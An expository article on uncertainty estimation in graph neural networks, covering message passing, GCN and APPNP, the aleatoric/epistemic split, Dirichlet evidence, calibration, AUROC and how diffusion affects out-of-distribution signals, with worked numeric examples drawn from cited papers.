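# Uncertainty in graph neural networks away from their training nodes

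## Graph networks, message passing and two kinds of uncertainty

A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph from each node's own features and those of the nodes around it. It can sort scientific papers into fields from their words and citations, or estimate traffic speeds on roads that have no sensor. In such problems most nodes have no label, and some of them are very different from the labeled nodes. A good network would make less confident predictions for those nodes, whether they are many edges away from the labeled ones, have unfamiliar features, or fall in an unfamiliar part of the network's internal representation.

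Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained five graph networks to estimate traffic speeds on a road network and pooled their predictions. The pooled speeds were closer to the truth than a constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But the networks did worse on negative log-likelihood, a score that rises with confident mistakes, so lower is better. They got 2.39 and the constant guess got 1.37. Their uncertainty was low across the map, with occasional spikes at places where the speed was already known, so someone relying on the map would get no warning of a shaky prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that people who have such a warning can often refuse or delay a decision, or collect more data.

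### An attributed graph with few labels

An attributed graph consists of $N$ nodes, the edges between them, and $D$ features for every node. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair, and the feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. In node classification, each node also belongs to one of $C$ classes, and the task is to predict the class of the nodes whose labels are missing.

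The running example is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes, with 5,429 citation links. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of the citations and described each paper by which of 1,433 words it contains. They trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 in all, about 5% of the graph. These 140 papers are the training nodes, whose labels the model receives during training. The model also uses the words and citations of the other papers.

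### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

Almost every method in this field rests on message passing, a scheme under which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gathered at least eight earlier models. Each node $v$ starts with its own features as its representation, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. One layer then updates every node from its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$:

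$$m_v = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)} M\left(h_v^{(l)}, h_w^{(l)}\right), \qquad h_v^{(l+1)} = U\left(h_v^{(l)}, m_v\right)$$

The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's current representation. Training can adjust both functions. After two layers, a node's representation depends only on nodes up to two edges away.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is a particularly plain case. For all nodes at once, a layer is

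$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one node's representation in each row, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links $\tilde{d}_v$ for each node $v$, including the self-link. Neighbour $w$ therefore enters node $v$'s sum with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_w}$. If a paper and its three neighbours each have three neighbours, every weight in the paper's sum is 1/4, so the layer averages the representations of the paper and its neighbours and then applies the learned weights.

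The usual model stacks two such layers and ends in a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the correct class at the 140 training nodes. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer GCN, which uses the graph's edges, reaches 79.8% accuracy on a citation network, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignores them.

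Averaging over neighbours helps because papers mostly cite papers in their own field. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is called heterophily. Homophily is not part of the GCN's training objective, but averaging over neighbours comes close to building it in as an assumption. Message passing can still work under heterophily, since a learned layer can exploit a regular pattern of differences, and Vieira and colleagues got useful predictions from it on one heterophilic graph. However, a neighbour's label or certainty is weaker evidence about a node when the graph is heterophilic.

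### Predicting first and diffusing afterwards

Two layers carry information across at most two edges, but in CoraML, a dataset of 2,810 papers closely related to Cora, the average shortest path between two papers has more than five. Adding layers extends the reach, but repeated averaging makes nodes harder to tell apart, and in the limit the result depends on the whole graph and not on the starting node. Each extra layer also adds weights to train.

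Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, got around both problems by separating the neural network from the graph. In their model, APPNP, an ordinary network $f$ first scores the classes for each node from that node's features alone, giving $Z^{(0)} = H = f(X)$. The scores then spread over the edges by repeated averaging:

$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1 - r)\,\hat{A} Z^{(k)} + r H$$

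This second stage is diffusion, meaning repeated averaging over the edges with no learned weights. The constant $r$ is a restart probability. It comes from personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walker visits them when the walker jumps back to a chosen home node with probability $r$ at every step. Because of the restart, each node keeps a view of the graph centred on itself however many steps the diffusion runs. Carried on for ever, the process arrives at

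$$Z = r\left(I - (1 - r)\hat{A}\right)^{-1} H = r\sum_{k \ge 0} (1 - r)^k \hat{A}^k H$$

followed by a softmax. The sum shows where the influence comes from. With $r = 0.1$, the node's own scores get a coefficient of 0.1, one-step walks get 0.09, and walks of three steps or more together get 0.73, though some of those walks circle back to nearby nodes. A larger $r$ keeps the view more local.

Klicpera and colleagues trained both stages together, so that the network learns scores that work well after diffusion. Over 100 runs on CoraML, APPNP averaged 85.1% accuracy, a modest gain over the 83.4% of a carefully tuned GCN. For uncertainty, the separation of the two stages matters more than the accuracy, because it gives each node scores based only on its own features, before diffusion mixes in its neighbours' scores. The graph posterior network, a later model, diffuses evidence instead of scores.

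### Are the test nodes in the training graph?

Kipf and Welling's experiment is transductive, meaning that the training graph includes the test papers, with their words and citations, but not their labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification on Non-Sparse Graphs Using Low-Rank Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes this as a fixed dataset to which nobody will add new points, so the network maps one complete feature matrix to one complete table of outputs. In an inductive setting, the test nodes are added only after training, as next year's papers would be.

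In a test of uncertainty, it is easy to miss the difference between nodes that were absent during training and nodes that were in the graph but whose classes were withheld. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, withheld some classes from training to find out whether a network would flag their nodes as unfamiliar, but left those nodes in the graph. Their features could still enter the representations of labelled neighbours and affect the learned weights, so these nodes were less new to the network than nodes that did not exist at training time.

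### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and cannot be removed by collecting more, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. More study will not help anyone predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. In Cora, a paper that uses genetic algorithms to train neural networks may belong to either field however many labels one collects, so the uncertainty about its class is aleatoric. The uncertainty is epistemic when a paper is full of words that appear in none of the 140 labelled papers.

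Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when each item has one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of features and kind of model.

To put numbers on the two kinds, most researchers use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 for an even split between two classes. Suppose $M$ models give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for a node, with average $\bar{p}$. The split that Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out is then

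$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the doubt each model has on its own. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the class and the choice of model, and it measures how much the models disagree. Two models and two classes are enough to see it work:

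| Node | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

A and B have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. At A both models give even odds, while at B each makes a fairly confident prediction but the two predictions conflict. C is the dangerous case because the epistemic term measures only disagreement between the models. If C is unlike the training nodes and both models make the same mistake, the term is still zero.

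The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats this split as standard, but there is some reason to doubt the labels given to the two parts. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the algebra but dispute the interpretation. With two classes, a belief spread evenly over every possible probability usually represents complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. A belief split evenly between certainty in one class and certainty in the other has a full bit, although it rules out every probability except 0 and 1.

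Small ensembles add another distortion, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. If one of two models predicts (1, 0) and the other predicts (0.9, 0.1), the expected entropy is 0.23 bits and the mutual information is 0.05 bits, so the "aleatoric" part is more than four times the "epistemic" part. With two models and two classes, no other pair of predictions with the same total uncertainty has a larger epistemic share. Adding models loosens this limit.

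### A distribution over probabilities

One network can also express both kinds of uncertainty if it outputs a distribution over class probabilities in place of a single set of them. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class and a density proportional to $\prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c - 1}$. With $S = \sum_c \alpha_c$, the average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / S$, and its variance is

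$$\frac{\alpha_c (S - \alpha_c)}{S^2 (S + 1)}$$

so a larger $S$ packs the distribution more tightly around its mean.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced a classifier's softmax with a non-negative output. They treated this output as the evidence for each class, $e_c = \alpha_c - 1$, where $\alpha_c$ is the Dirichlet parameter for class $c$. Evidence behaves like a count of examples in favour of a class, although the network computes it from learned weights rather than counting examples. When there is no evidence for any class, the Dirichlet parameters are all 1 and every set of class probabilities is equally likely.

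Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(50,50,50) both give each of three classes an average probability of one third. In the first, the standard deviation of each probability is 0.24, so the true probabilities could be almost anything. In the second, which represents evidence equivalent to 49 examples of each class, it is 0.04, so the true probabilities are very likely close to one third. Vacuity, $C/S$, measures the lack of evidence and is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The software package *probly* (2026) uses it as the epistemic measure for networks of this type.

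Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this same contrast to bring vacuity to graphs in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, arguing that neither half of the entropy split distinguishes an unfamiliar node from a conflicted one. This is an overstatement, because the mutual information ranks the two correctly, at 0.38 bits for Dir(1,1,1) and 0.01 for Dir(50,50,50). But under total ignorance, the split wrongly counts 1.20 of the 1.58 bits as aleatoric.

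The term "aleatoric uncertainty" can refer to different quantities in different papers. Stadler and colleagues use it for the entropy of the Dirichlet's mean, which is the total uncertainty in the entropy split.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Most tests mix ordinary nodes with out-of-distribution (OOD) nodes, whose features, class or position in the graph differ from what training covered, and check whether the OOD nodes get higher uncertainty. The results are usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD node gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the estimate as the share of all pairs of one OOD and one ordinary node in which the OOD node scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

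Suppose two OOD nodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary nodes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an OOD node with an ordinary one, and AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the OOD node scores higher. The node at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary nodes and the node at 0.4 scores higher than two, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Chance gives 50%. If the OOD nodes scored 0.25 and 0.1 instead, only one pair would be in the right order and AUROC would drop to 17%. The score would still carry information about which nodes are OOD, but it would tend to rank them below the ordinary ones.

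AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the uncertainties have sensible sizes. It also does not account for how rare OOD nodes are, a weakness that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes. If 1% of nodes are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 85% of its alarms are false.

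AUROC can fall far below 50%. Stadler and colleagues replaced the word features of some CoraML papers with random noise and computed an uncertainty score from a GCN's outputs. The GCN classified only 18% of the noisy papers correctly, yet the AUROC was 0.32%, which means that the noisy paper had the lower uncertainty score in more than 99% of pairs of one noisy and one unaltered paper.

Inverting such a score would fix it only if the error always ran in the same direction. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, tested one of Zhao and colleagues' evidential networks on PubMed, a larger citation network. The network's epistemic score reached an AUROC of 100% when the noise was extreme, but only 29% when the noise looked more like ordinary word features. A user who does not know in advance what kind of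 unusual node will appear therefore cannot know whether to invert the score.

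## What distance from the training nodes means and what uncertainty should do

On a graph, a node can be far from the training nodes in at least three ways. Its hop distance is the number of edges on the shortest path to the nearest training node. Its feature distance is the gap between its own features and those of the most similar training node, whatever the edges look like. Its latent distance is the same kind of gap in the network's internal representation, so it depends on the features, the edges and the learned weights. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the set of training nodes,

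$$d_{\text{hop}}(v) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{L}} \text{hops}(v,u), \qquad d_{\text{feat}}(v) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{L}} \lVert x_v - x_u \rVert, \qquad d_{\text{lat}}(v) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{L}} \lVert h_v - h_u \rVert$$

Four invented papers in Cora, seen by a two-layer GCN, show how far these can disagree:

| Paper | Hop distance | Feature distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: garbled text, cites a training paper | 1 | Large | Moderate |
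| B: ordinary text, ten links from any training paper | 10 | Small | Small |
| C: ordinary text, no links at all | Infinite | Small | Fairly small |
| D: a field absent from training, two links from a training paper | 2 | Moderate | Possibly small |

The GCN averages paper A's features with those of its neighbours, so A's representation is less unusual than its text. If A's features lie 8 units from those of three ordinary neighbours, and all four papers have a weight of 1/4, one round of averaging leaves A only 2 units from the neighbours' original features. Paper C has no neighbours, so its representation comes only from its own words. Training did not require the network to represent the words that mark paper D's new field, so D's representation may be close to those of papers in a known class. The network will also misclassify D, because it has no output for the correct class.

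CoraML contains papers like A and C. Stadler and colleagues ranked its papers by how uncertain their graph posterior network was about each one. When the ranking used only the papers' text, the most uncertain included some whose "abstract" was little more than a report number and a date. When it also used information from neighbouring papers, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lay outside the graph's largest connected component.

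### Do errors grow with distance?

Asking for more uncertainty at distant nodes makes sense only if predictions are worse there. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether they are on the citation networks Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. They averaged each node's features with its neighbours' twice, with no learned weights, and measured the distance from each test node's result to the nearest training node's. This aggregated-feature distance stands in for latent distance and does not depend on any particular trained network.

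In each of 40 trials, they drew 20 random training nodes per class and sorted 1,000 test nodes into five equal groups by distance. Accuracy fell with distance for all four graph networks they tried, except for APPNP on Cora. Grouping by hop distance gave a similar trend, but grouping by centrality, such as a node's number of links, mostly did not. This suggests that a node's relation to the training nodes matters more than its general importance in the graph.

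A plain neural network that never uses the edges also did worse on the farther groups. Ma and colleagues suspected that this was due to homophily, since papers that are close in the graph also tend to use similar words. They tested this by adding independent noise to every node's features, which weakens the link between graph distance and feature similarity. The trend then disappeared for the plain network on Cora and PubMed but remained for the graph networks. So graph distance and feature distance usually increase together in real data, and a correlation between errors and one of them does not show that this distance causes the errors.

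There is also some theory behind the trend. Suppose that the probability $\eta_k$ of each class $k$ changes smoothly with the aggregated features $z$:

$$|\eta_k(z) - \eta_k(z')| \le c\,\lVert z - z' \rVert$$

A test node at distance $\epsilon$ from a training node then has class probabilities within $c\epsilon$ of that node's, so what the network learned from the training node still roughly applies. With further assumptions about how well the training nodes represent the test group, Ma and colleagues derived an upper limit on the group's error that rises with $\epsilon$. The error itself can stay flat while its upper limit rises, so the evidence that error grows with distance comes mostly from the experiments.

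Hop distance distinguishes poorly between test nodes when labels are plentiful. On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, Ma and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes, so most test nodes were one hop from a training node, and accuracy dropped only in the last two of twenty groups. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, also found hop distance unreliable on CiteSeer, where homophily is weaker. They proposed a score that sums a node's proximity to every labelled node, measured by the personalised PageRank that APPNP uses. A node two hops from ten training nodes gets a higher score than a node two hops from only one. This score tracked accuracy more consistently than hop distance did, but its relationship with accuracy also faded once most nodes had a label nearby.

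*On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) used 30 random training sets of five nodes per class for comparison, and found that networks generalised better from sets that were closer on average to the rest of the graph. So errors do grow with distance, at least when labels are scarce.

### Calibration by hop distance

Extra errors would do less harm if the network's confidence fell to match. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class, and a network is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy: among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

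$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, trained GCNs and graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, on seven graphs. They assigned each node the calibration error of its confidence bin and compared these errors by hop distance from the nearest training node. Training nodes and their direct neighbours tended to have the lowest calibration errors. Calibration was also worse at nodes less confident than their neighbours, and much better at nodes whose neighbours strongly agreed with them about the class.

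The measurement cannot show whether distant nodes are overconfident. Each bin pools nodes from all distances, so a distant node can get a high error because its confidence is middling and middling predictions are badly calibrated across the whole graph. The error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Since most of these networks were underconfident, the higher error farther out may be partly due to underconfidence.

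### Too cautious on ordinary nodes, too sure on extreme ones

Image classifiers are usually overconfident, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in graph networks in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*. On all four citation graphs in the study, GCNs and graph attention networks were right more often than their confidence implied. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, saw the same with five kinds of network on three graphs. On Cora, their GCN had an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 23.5%. If nearly all the calibration error was underconfidence, the GCN's average confidence was about 58%.

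Underconfidence is common but not universal. Hsu and colleagues found almost none on Coauthor Physics, a network of researchers. Underconfidence also depends on how the model is trained. When Liu and colleagues added a calibration term to the training objective, the graph attention network's ECE on Cora fell from 17.3% to 5.3% with almost no change in accuracy.

These results are for ordinary test nodes. They reversed when Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of a growing share of CoraML papers with Gaussian noise. With only 20% of the papers altered, the standard networks' accuracy had dropped by more than 50%, yet their average certainty rose. Sufficiently extreme inputs can provably cause this kind of overconfidence in networks built from ReLU layers.

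Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, worked out the shift for a simpler case: a linear network on an artificial graph with two classes. Let $t$ be the size of the network's score for its chosen class. Its confidence is $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, but its accuracy at that score turns out to be $\sigma(\kappa t)$. The network is calibrated when $\kappa = 1$, underconfident when $\kappa$ is larger and overconfident when it is smaller. If the network starts out calibrated and every node's features then become noisier,

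$$\kappa = \frac{4h(1-h)\rho + 1}{4h(1-h)\rho + 1 + \gamma}$$

where $h$ is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, $\rho$ is the strength of the class signal relative to the original noise, and $\gamma$ is the variance of the added noise relative to the original. Take $h = 0.8$, $\rho = 1$ and added noise with four times the original variance. Then $\kappa$ is 0.29, and a score of 2 comes with 88% confidence but only 64% accuracy. Since $\gamma$ appears only in the denominator, added noise can push the network only towards overconfidence.

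A change in the neighbourhood can make a network either overconfident or underconfident. In the same model, a network calibrated at $h = 0.8$ becomes overconfident on a graph with $h = 0.6$, where $\kappa$ is 0.28, and underconfident on one with $h = 0.9$, where $\kappa$ is 1.61. Measuring hop distance, or the distance between a node's own features and the training features, would not reveal this change, because the change is in how the classes mix along the edges.

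The noise result held up on five real graphs, where Bahi used a linear classifier on features averaged over several hops. The clearest case was roman-empire, a strongly heterophilic graph. Without added noise, confidence was 7 percentage points below accuracy, and with the strongest noise it was 57 points above. On the questions graph, which is highly homophilic and had 97% accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed.

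A network can therefore be underconfident on ordinary nodes and overconfident on extreme ones, and temperature scaling, the standard remedy for underconfidence, can make the overconfidence worse. It divides every score by one constant $T$, fitted on ordinary labelled nodes. If the network is underconfident on those nodes, $T$ is below 1. With $T = 0.5$, confidence on an ordinary node with a score of 1 rises from 73% to 88%, which may be an improvement. But confidence on the noisy node with a score of 2 rises from 88% to 98%, while its accuracy stays at 64%. On roman-empire with noisy features, a temperature fitted before the noise was added raised the ECE from 14.5% to 20.6%. The same procedure lowered the ECE on the other four graphs.

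A temperature chosen with the labels of the noisy nodes reduced the ECE to 2.4% or less on every graph, so a single constant can be enough when all nodes have changed in the same way. But users don't have those labels. Bahi tried to estimate accuracy without them and on one graph got 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, which made calibration far worse.

### Good calibration without a warning

Even a perfect ECE does not mean that uncertainty rises where it should. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, all with 80% confidence. Of these, 900 are for ordinary nodes and 85% are right, while 100 are for distant nodes and 35% are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the network is underconfident on the ordinary nodes and badly overconfident on the distant ones, and a user cannot tell the two groups apart by their confidence scores.

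A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell OOD nodes from ordinary ones. In Vieira and colleagues' results on Tolokers2, a classification dataset, a constant prediction had an ECE of 0.0% after rounding, against 7.9% for a graph network. The constant was less accurate, at 78% against 85%, and would have an AUROC of exactly 50% on any test with OOD nodes, because every comparison is a tie. Conversely, a network that gave every OOD node 60% confidence and every ordinary node 70%, but was right about 95% of the ordinary ones, would separate the two groups perfectly and still be poorly calibrated.

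On the road network, Vieira and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats speeds on nearby roads as related. Its uncertainty did increase away from the sensors, and it had the smallest typical error, 11.1, and the best negative log-likelihood, 0.98. The roads had no informative features, so predictions had to rely almost entirely on position. In a citation network, a paper's text can compensate for its distance from the training nodes, so it is less obvious that uncertainty should rise with every hop.

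### Three axioms

A more general account of what uncertainty should do began with graphs whose nodes have no features. *The Power of Certainty* (Eswaran, Günnemann and Faloutsos, 2017) gives the example of a man choosing a phone on the advice of two friends. Alice is very sure of a mild preference, 60 to 40 for an iPhone, while Bob is unsure but leans 65 to 35 towards Android. Averaging the percentages favours Android. But if Alice's view rests on the equivalent of 100 observations and Bob's on 10, pooling the counts favours the iPhone by 63.5 to 46.5.

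Eswaran and colleagues turned this into three axioms. If the classes of linked nodes are unrelated, neighbours should not change a node's belief. More certain neighbours should have more influence. When a neighbour becomes more certain, the node should become more certain too.

Stadler and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 to homophilic graphs whose nodes do have features, with three axioms of their own:

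1. Without the influence of neighbours, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and the more these differ from the training features, the more uncertain it should be.
2. All else being equal, if a node's own prediction is more epistemically certain, its neighbours' final predictions should become more epistemically certain.
3. All else being equal, a node's final prediction should have more aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours' own predictions are ambiguous or conflict with one another.

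The first axiom covers both kinds of uncertainty. If an isolated node's features are unusual enough, the model should predict what it would with no information, which normally means equal probability for every class. The second axiom extends this to connected nodes, so a node with unusual features should also make the model less certain about its neighbours. This applies homophily to knowledge, since the nodes around a well-understood node are probably well understood too.

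The third axiom applies when a paper's neighbours disagree, for example when one has class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. It treats this disagreement as aleatoric, although the entropy split would count it as epistemic if it came from two models' predictions for a single node. This treatment is open to objection if the neighbours themselves are poorly understood.

The axioms determine less about the four invented papers than they appear to. The prediction for Paper A should be uncertain based on its text alone, but neighbours with confident predictions should make it more certain, and no axiom specifies how to weigh the two. The prediction for Paper B can be confident, since none of the axioms refers to the number of hops to a training node. Only the first axiom applies to Paper C, and ordinary text gives no particular reason for uncertainty. The model should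 flag Paper D as uncertain only if its text or its neighbours look unusual. It is more likely to do so if the graph contains many papers from the new field that cite one another, since each then has neighbours with uncertain predictions.

The axioms also compare nodes in a fixed graph, whereas Meneghini and colleagues further require epistemic uncertainty to shrink as more data come in.

### Just outside the training distribution

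Researchers largely agree that uncertainty should be high for nodes very unlike the training nodes. Stadler and colleagues proved that their model behaves this way for an isolated node. Under mild conditions, the evidence for every class approaches zero as the node's features grow without limit. The proof does not cover nodes that are only slightly unusual, and it is unclear how uncertain a model should be about those. Some researchers want a model to be robust to small changes and keep predicting with confidence, while others want it to flag anything new, however similar it looks to the training data. Stadler and colleagues left the question open and noted that it is unsettled even for data without a graph.

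Two more invented papers illustrate the difficulty. The first is about neural networks, a class in Cora, but comes from a later decade and uses many new terms. The second is from a field that isn't in Cora and borrows most of its vocabulary from neural networks. Both could be equally far from the training papers by all three distances. A user would probably want a confident, correct label for the first and a warning for the second, but an uncertainty score that depends only on distance would be the same for both.

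According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whether a node counts as out-of-distribution depends on the purpose of detection. If the aim is to find unknown classes, a familiar class from a new source is in-distribution and flagging it is a mistake, but if the aim is to find anything from a new source, it is out-of-distribution and should be flagged. A detector could therefore respond to the node in the same way on two benchmarks and do well on one but badly on the other. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a label can judge by accuracy. Confidence on the later neural-network paper is justified if the network still classifies such papers correctly, but no confidence is justified on the paper from the missing field.

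## How message passing spreads or hides the signal

A node's features may clearly show that it is unusual, but a graph network's predictions and most of its uncertainty scores also depend on the node's neighbours. Averaging over the neighbours can weaken this signal, spread it to ordinary nodes or make it more reliable, depending on how the unusual nodes are linked and which quantity the network averages.

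### One odd node among ordinary ones

Take a graph in which every node has four neighbours. One odd node has evidence 0 and all the others have evidence 10. After one round of averaging, in which each node also counts itself, the odd node and each of its neighbours have

$$\frac{0 + 4 \times 10}{5} = 8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 + 0 + 3 \times 10}{5} = 8$$

All five nodes now have evidence 8, while the rest of the graph still has evidence 10. The scores therefore show that the neighbourhood is unusual, but not which of the five nodes made it so.

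With a single odd node in a graph the size of Cora, the problem would barely lower AUROC, because the odd node ties with only four of the 2,707 others. The loss is larger when odd nodes are common and scattered at random. One round of averaging lowers a perfect AUROC to about 86% if they make up a tenth of the graph, and to about 75% if they make up half.

A second round breaks the tie but spreads the shortfall over more nodes. In a graph without short loops, the odd node stays at 8, its neighbours rise to 9.2 and the nodes two links away fall to 9.6, so the original shortfall of 10 is now spread over 17 nodes. A restart, as in personalised PageRank, also breaks the tie, because each node keeps a fixed fraction of its original evidence. With a restart probability of 0.1, one round gives the odd node 7.2 and its neighbours 8.2.

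When nodes have unequal numbers of links, averaging can make the odd node look more familiar than its neighbours, not just equally familiar. Suppose the odd node is a hub with no evidence of its own and 15 neighbours, each of which has three neighbours including the hub. If every other node starts with 10 units of evidence, a plain average over each node and its neighbours gives the hub 150/16, or 9.4, and each of its neighbours 30/4, or 7.5.

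### A cluster of odd nodes

A cluster of odd nodes keeps most of its signal. If a node and all four of its neighbours have evidence 0, averaging leaves that node at 0. A node at the edge of the cluster, with one ordinary neighbour, rises only to 2. That neighbour falls to 8 if it has no other link to the cluster, so the boundary is still easy to see.

Here averaging can even correct mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly assigns evidence 10 to one node deep inside the cluster. Averaging with its four neighbours lowers this to 2, which is much closer to the correct value. But the evidence for an ordinary node with four odd neighbours also falls to 2, and averaging cannot distinguish the two cases.

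Diffusion therefore tends to help in tests that withhold whole classes from training, at least on homophilic graphs, where papers from the missing field mostly cite one another. It tends to hurt when the tests add noise to randomly chosen nodes. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, saw both effects on CoraML with energy, a score computed from the network's outputs that is meant to be low near the training data. Diffusing the energy raised AUROC from 79.2% to 91.7% for withheld classes, but lowered it from 99.7% to 62.8% for nodes with Gaussian noise.

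### Averaging features early or evidence late

A GCN starts averaging at its first layer, before it has computed anything that could mark a node as unusual. One extreme feature can therefore shift the representations of ordinary neighbours without limit. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at every ordinary node and 1,000 at one unusual node. In the graph where every node has four neighbours, averaging once gives the unusual node and each of its neighbours a value of 200.8. If the unusual node's value were a million, all five would have about 200,000.

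Averaging evidence avoids this if the model first computes each node's evidence from that node's own features. Evidence cannot fall below zero, so an extreme node that makes up one-fifth of a neighbour's average can lower that average only from 10 to 8.

The difference appears in predictions for unaltered nodes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the classes. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong class. When they replaced some CoraML papers' features with Gaussian noise, a GCN's average score on the unaltered papers rose from 0.27 to 1.19, worse than the 0.86 it would have scored by giving each of the seven classes equal probability. The graph posterior network, which diffuses evidence, stayed at 0.32 on the unaltered papers.

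These two models differ in more than the order of their steps, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of averaging late. A second experiment comes closer to isolating it because it starts from an already trained GCN. Fuchsgruber and colleagues ran the GCN with every edge removed, so that each output depended only on the node's own features. They converted the outputs into evidence, using a correction that pushes the evidence towards zero far from the training data, and only then averaged the evidence over the edges. As the share of noisy nodes grew, accuracy held up about as well as the graph posterior network's, while a version without the correction lost accuracy rapidly.

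The correction matters because late averaging alone does not protect against noisy nodes. APPNP also averages after the neural network, but it averages class scores, which have no upper limit, so a noisy node with an enormous score can still dominate its neighbours' averages. The same would happen with evidence if the model were overconfident. An odd node with evidence 1,000 would raise each neighbour's evidence from 10 to 208.

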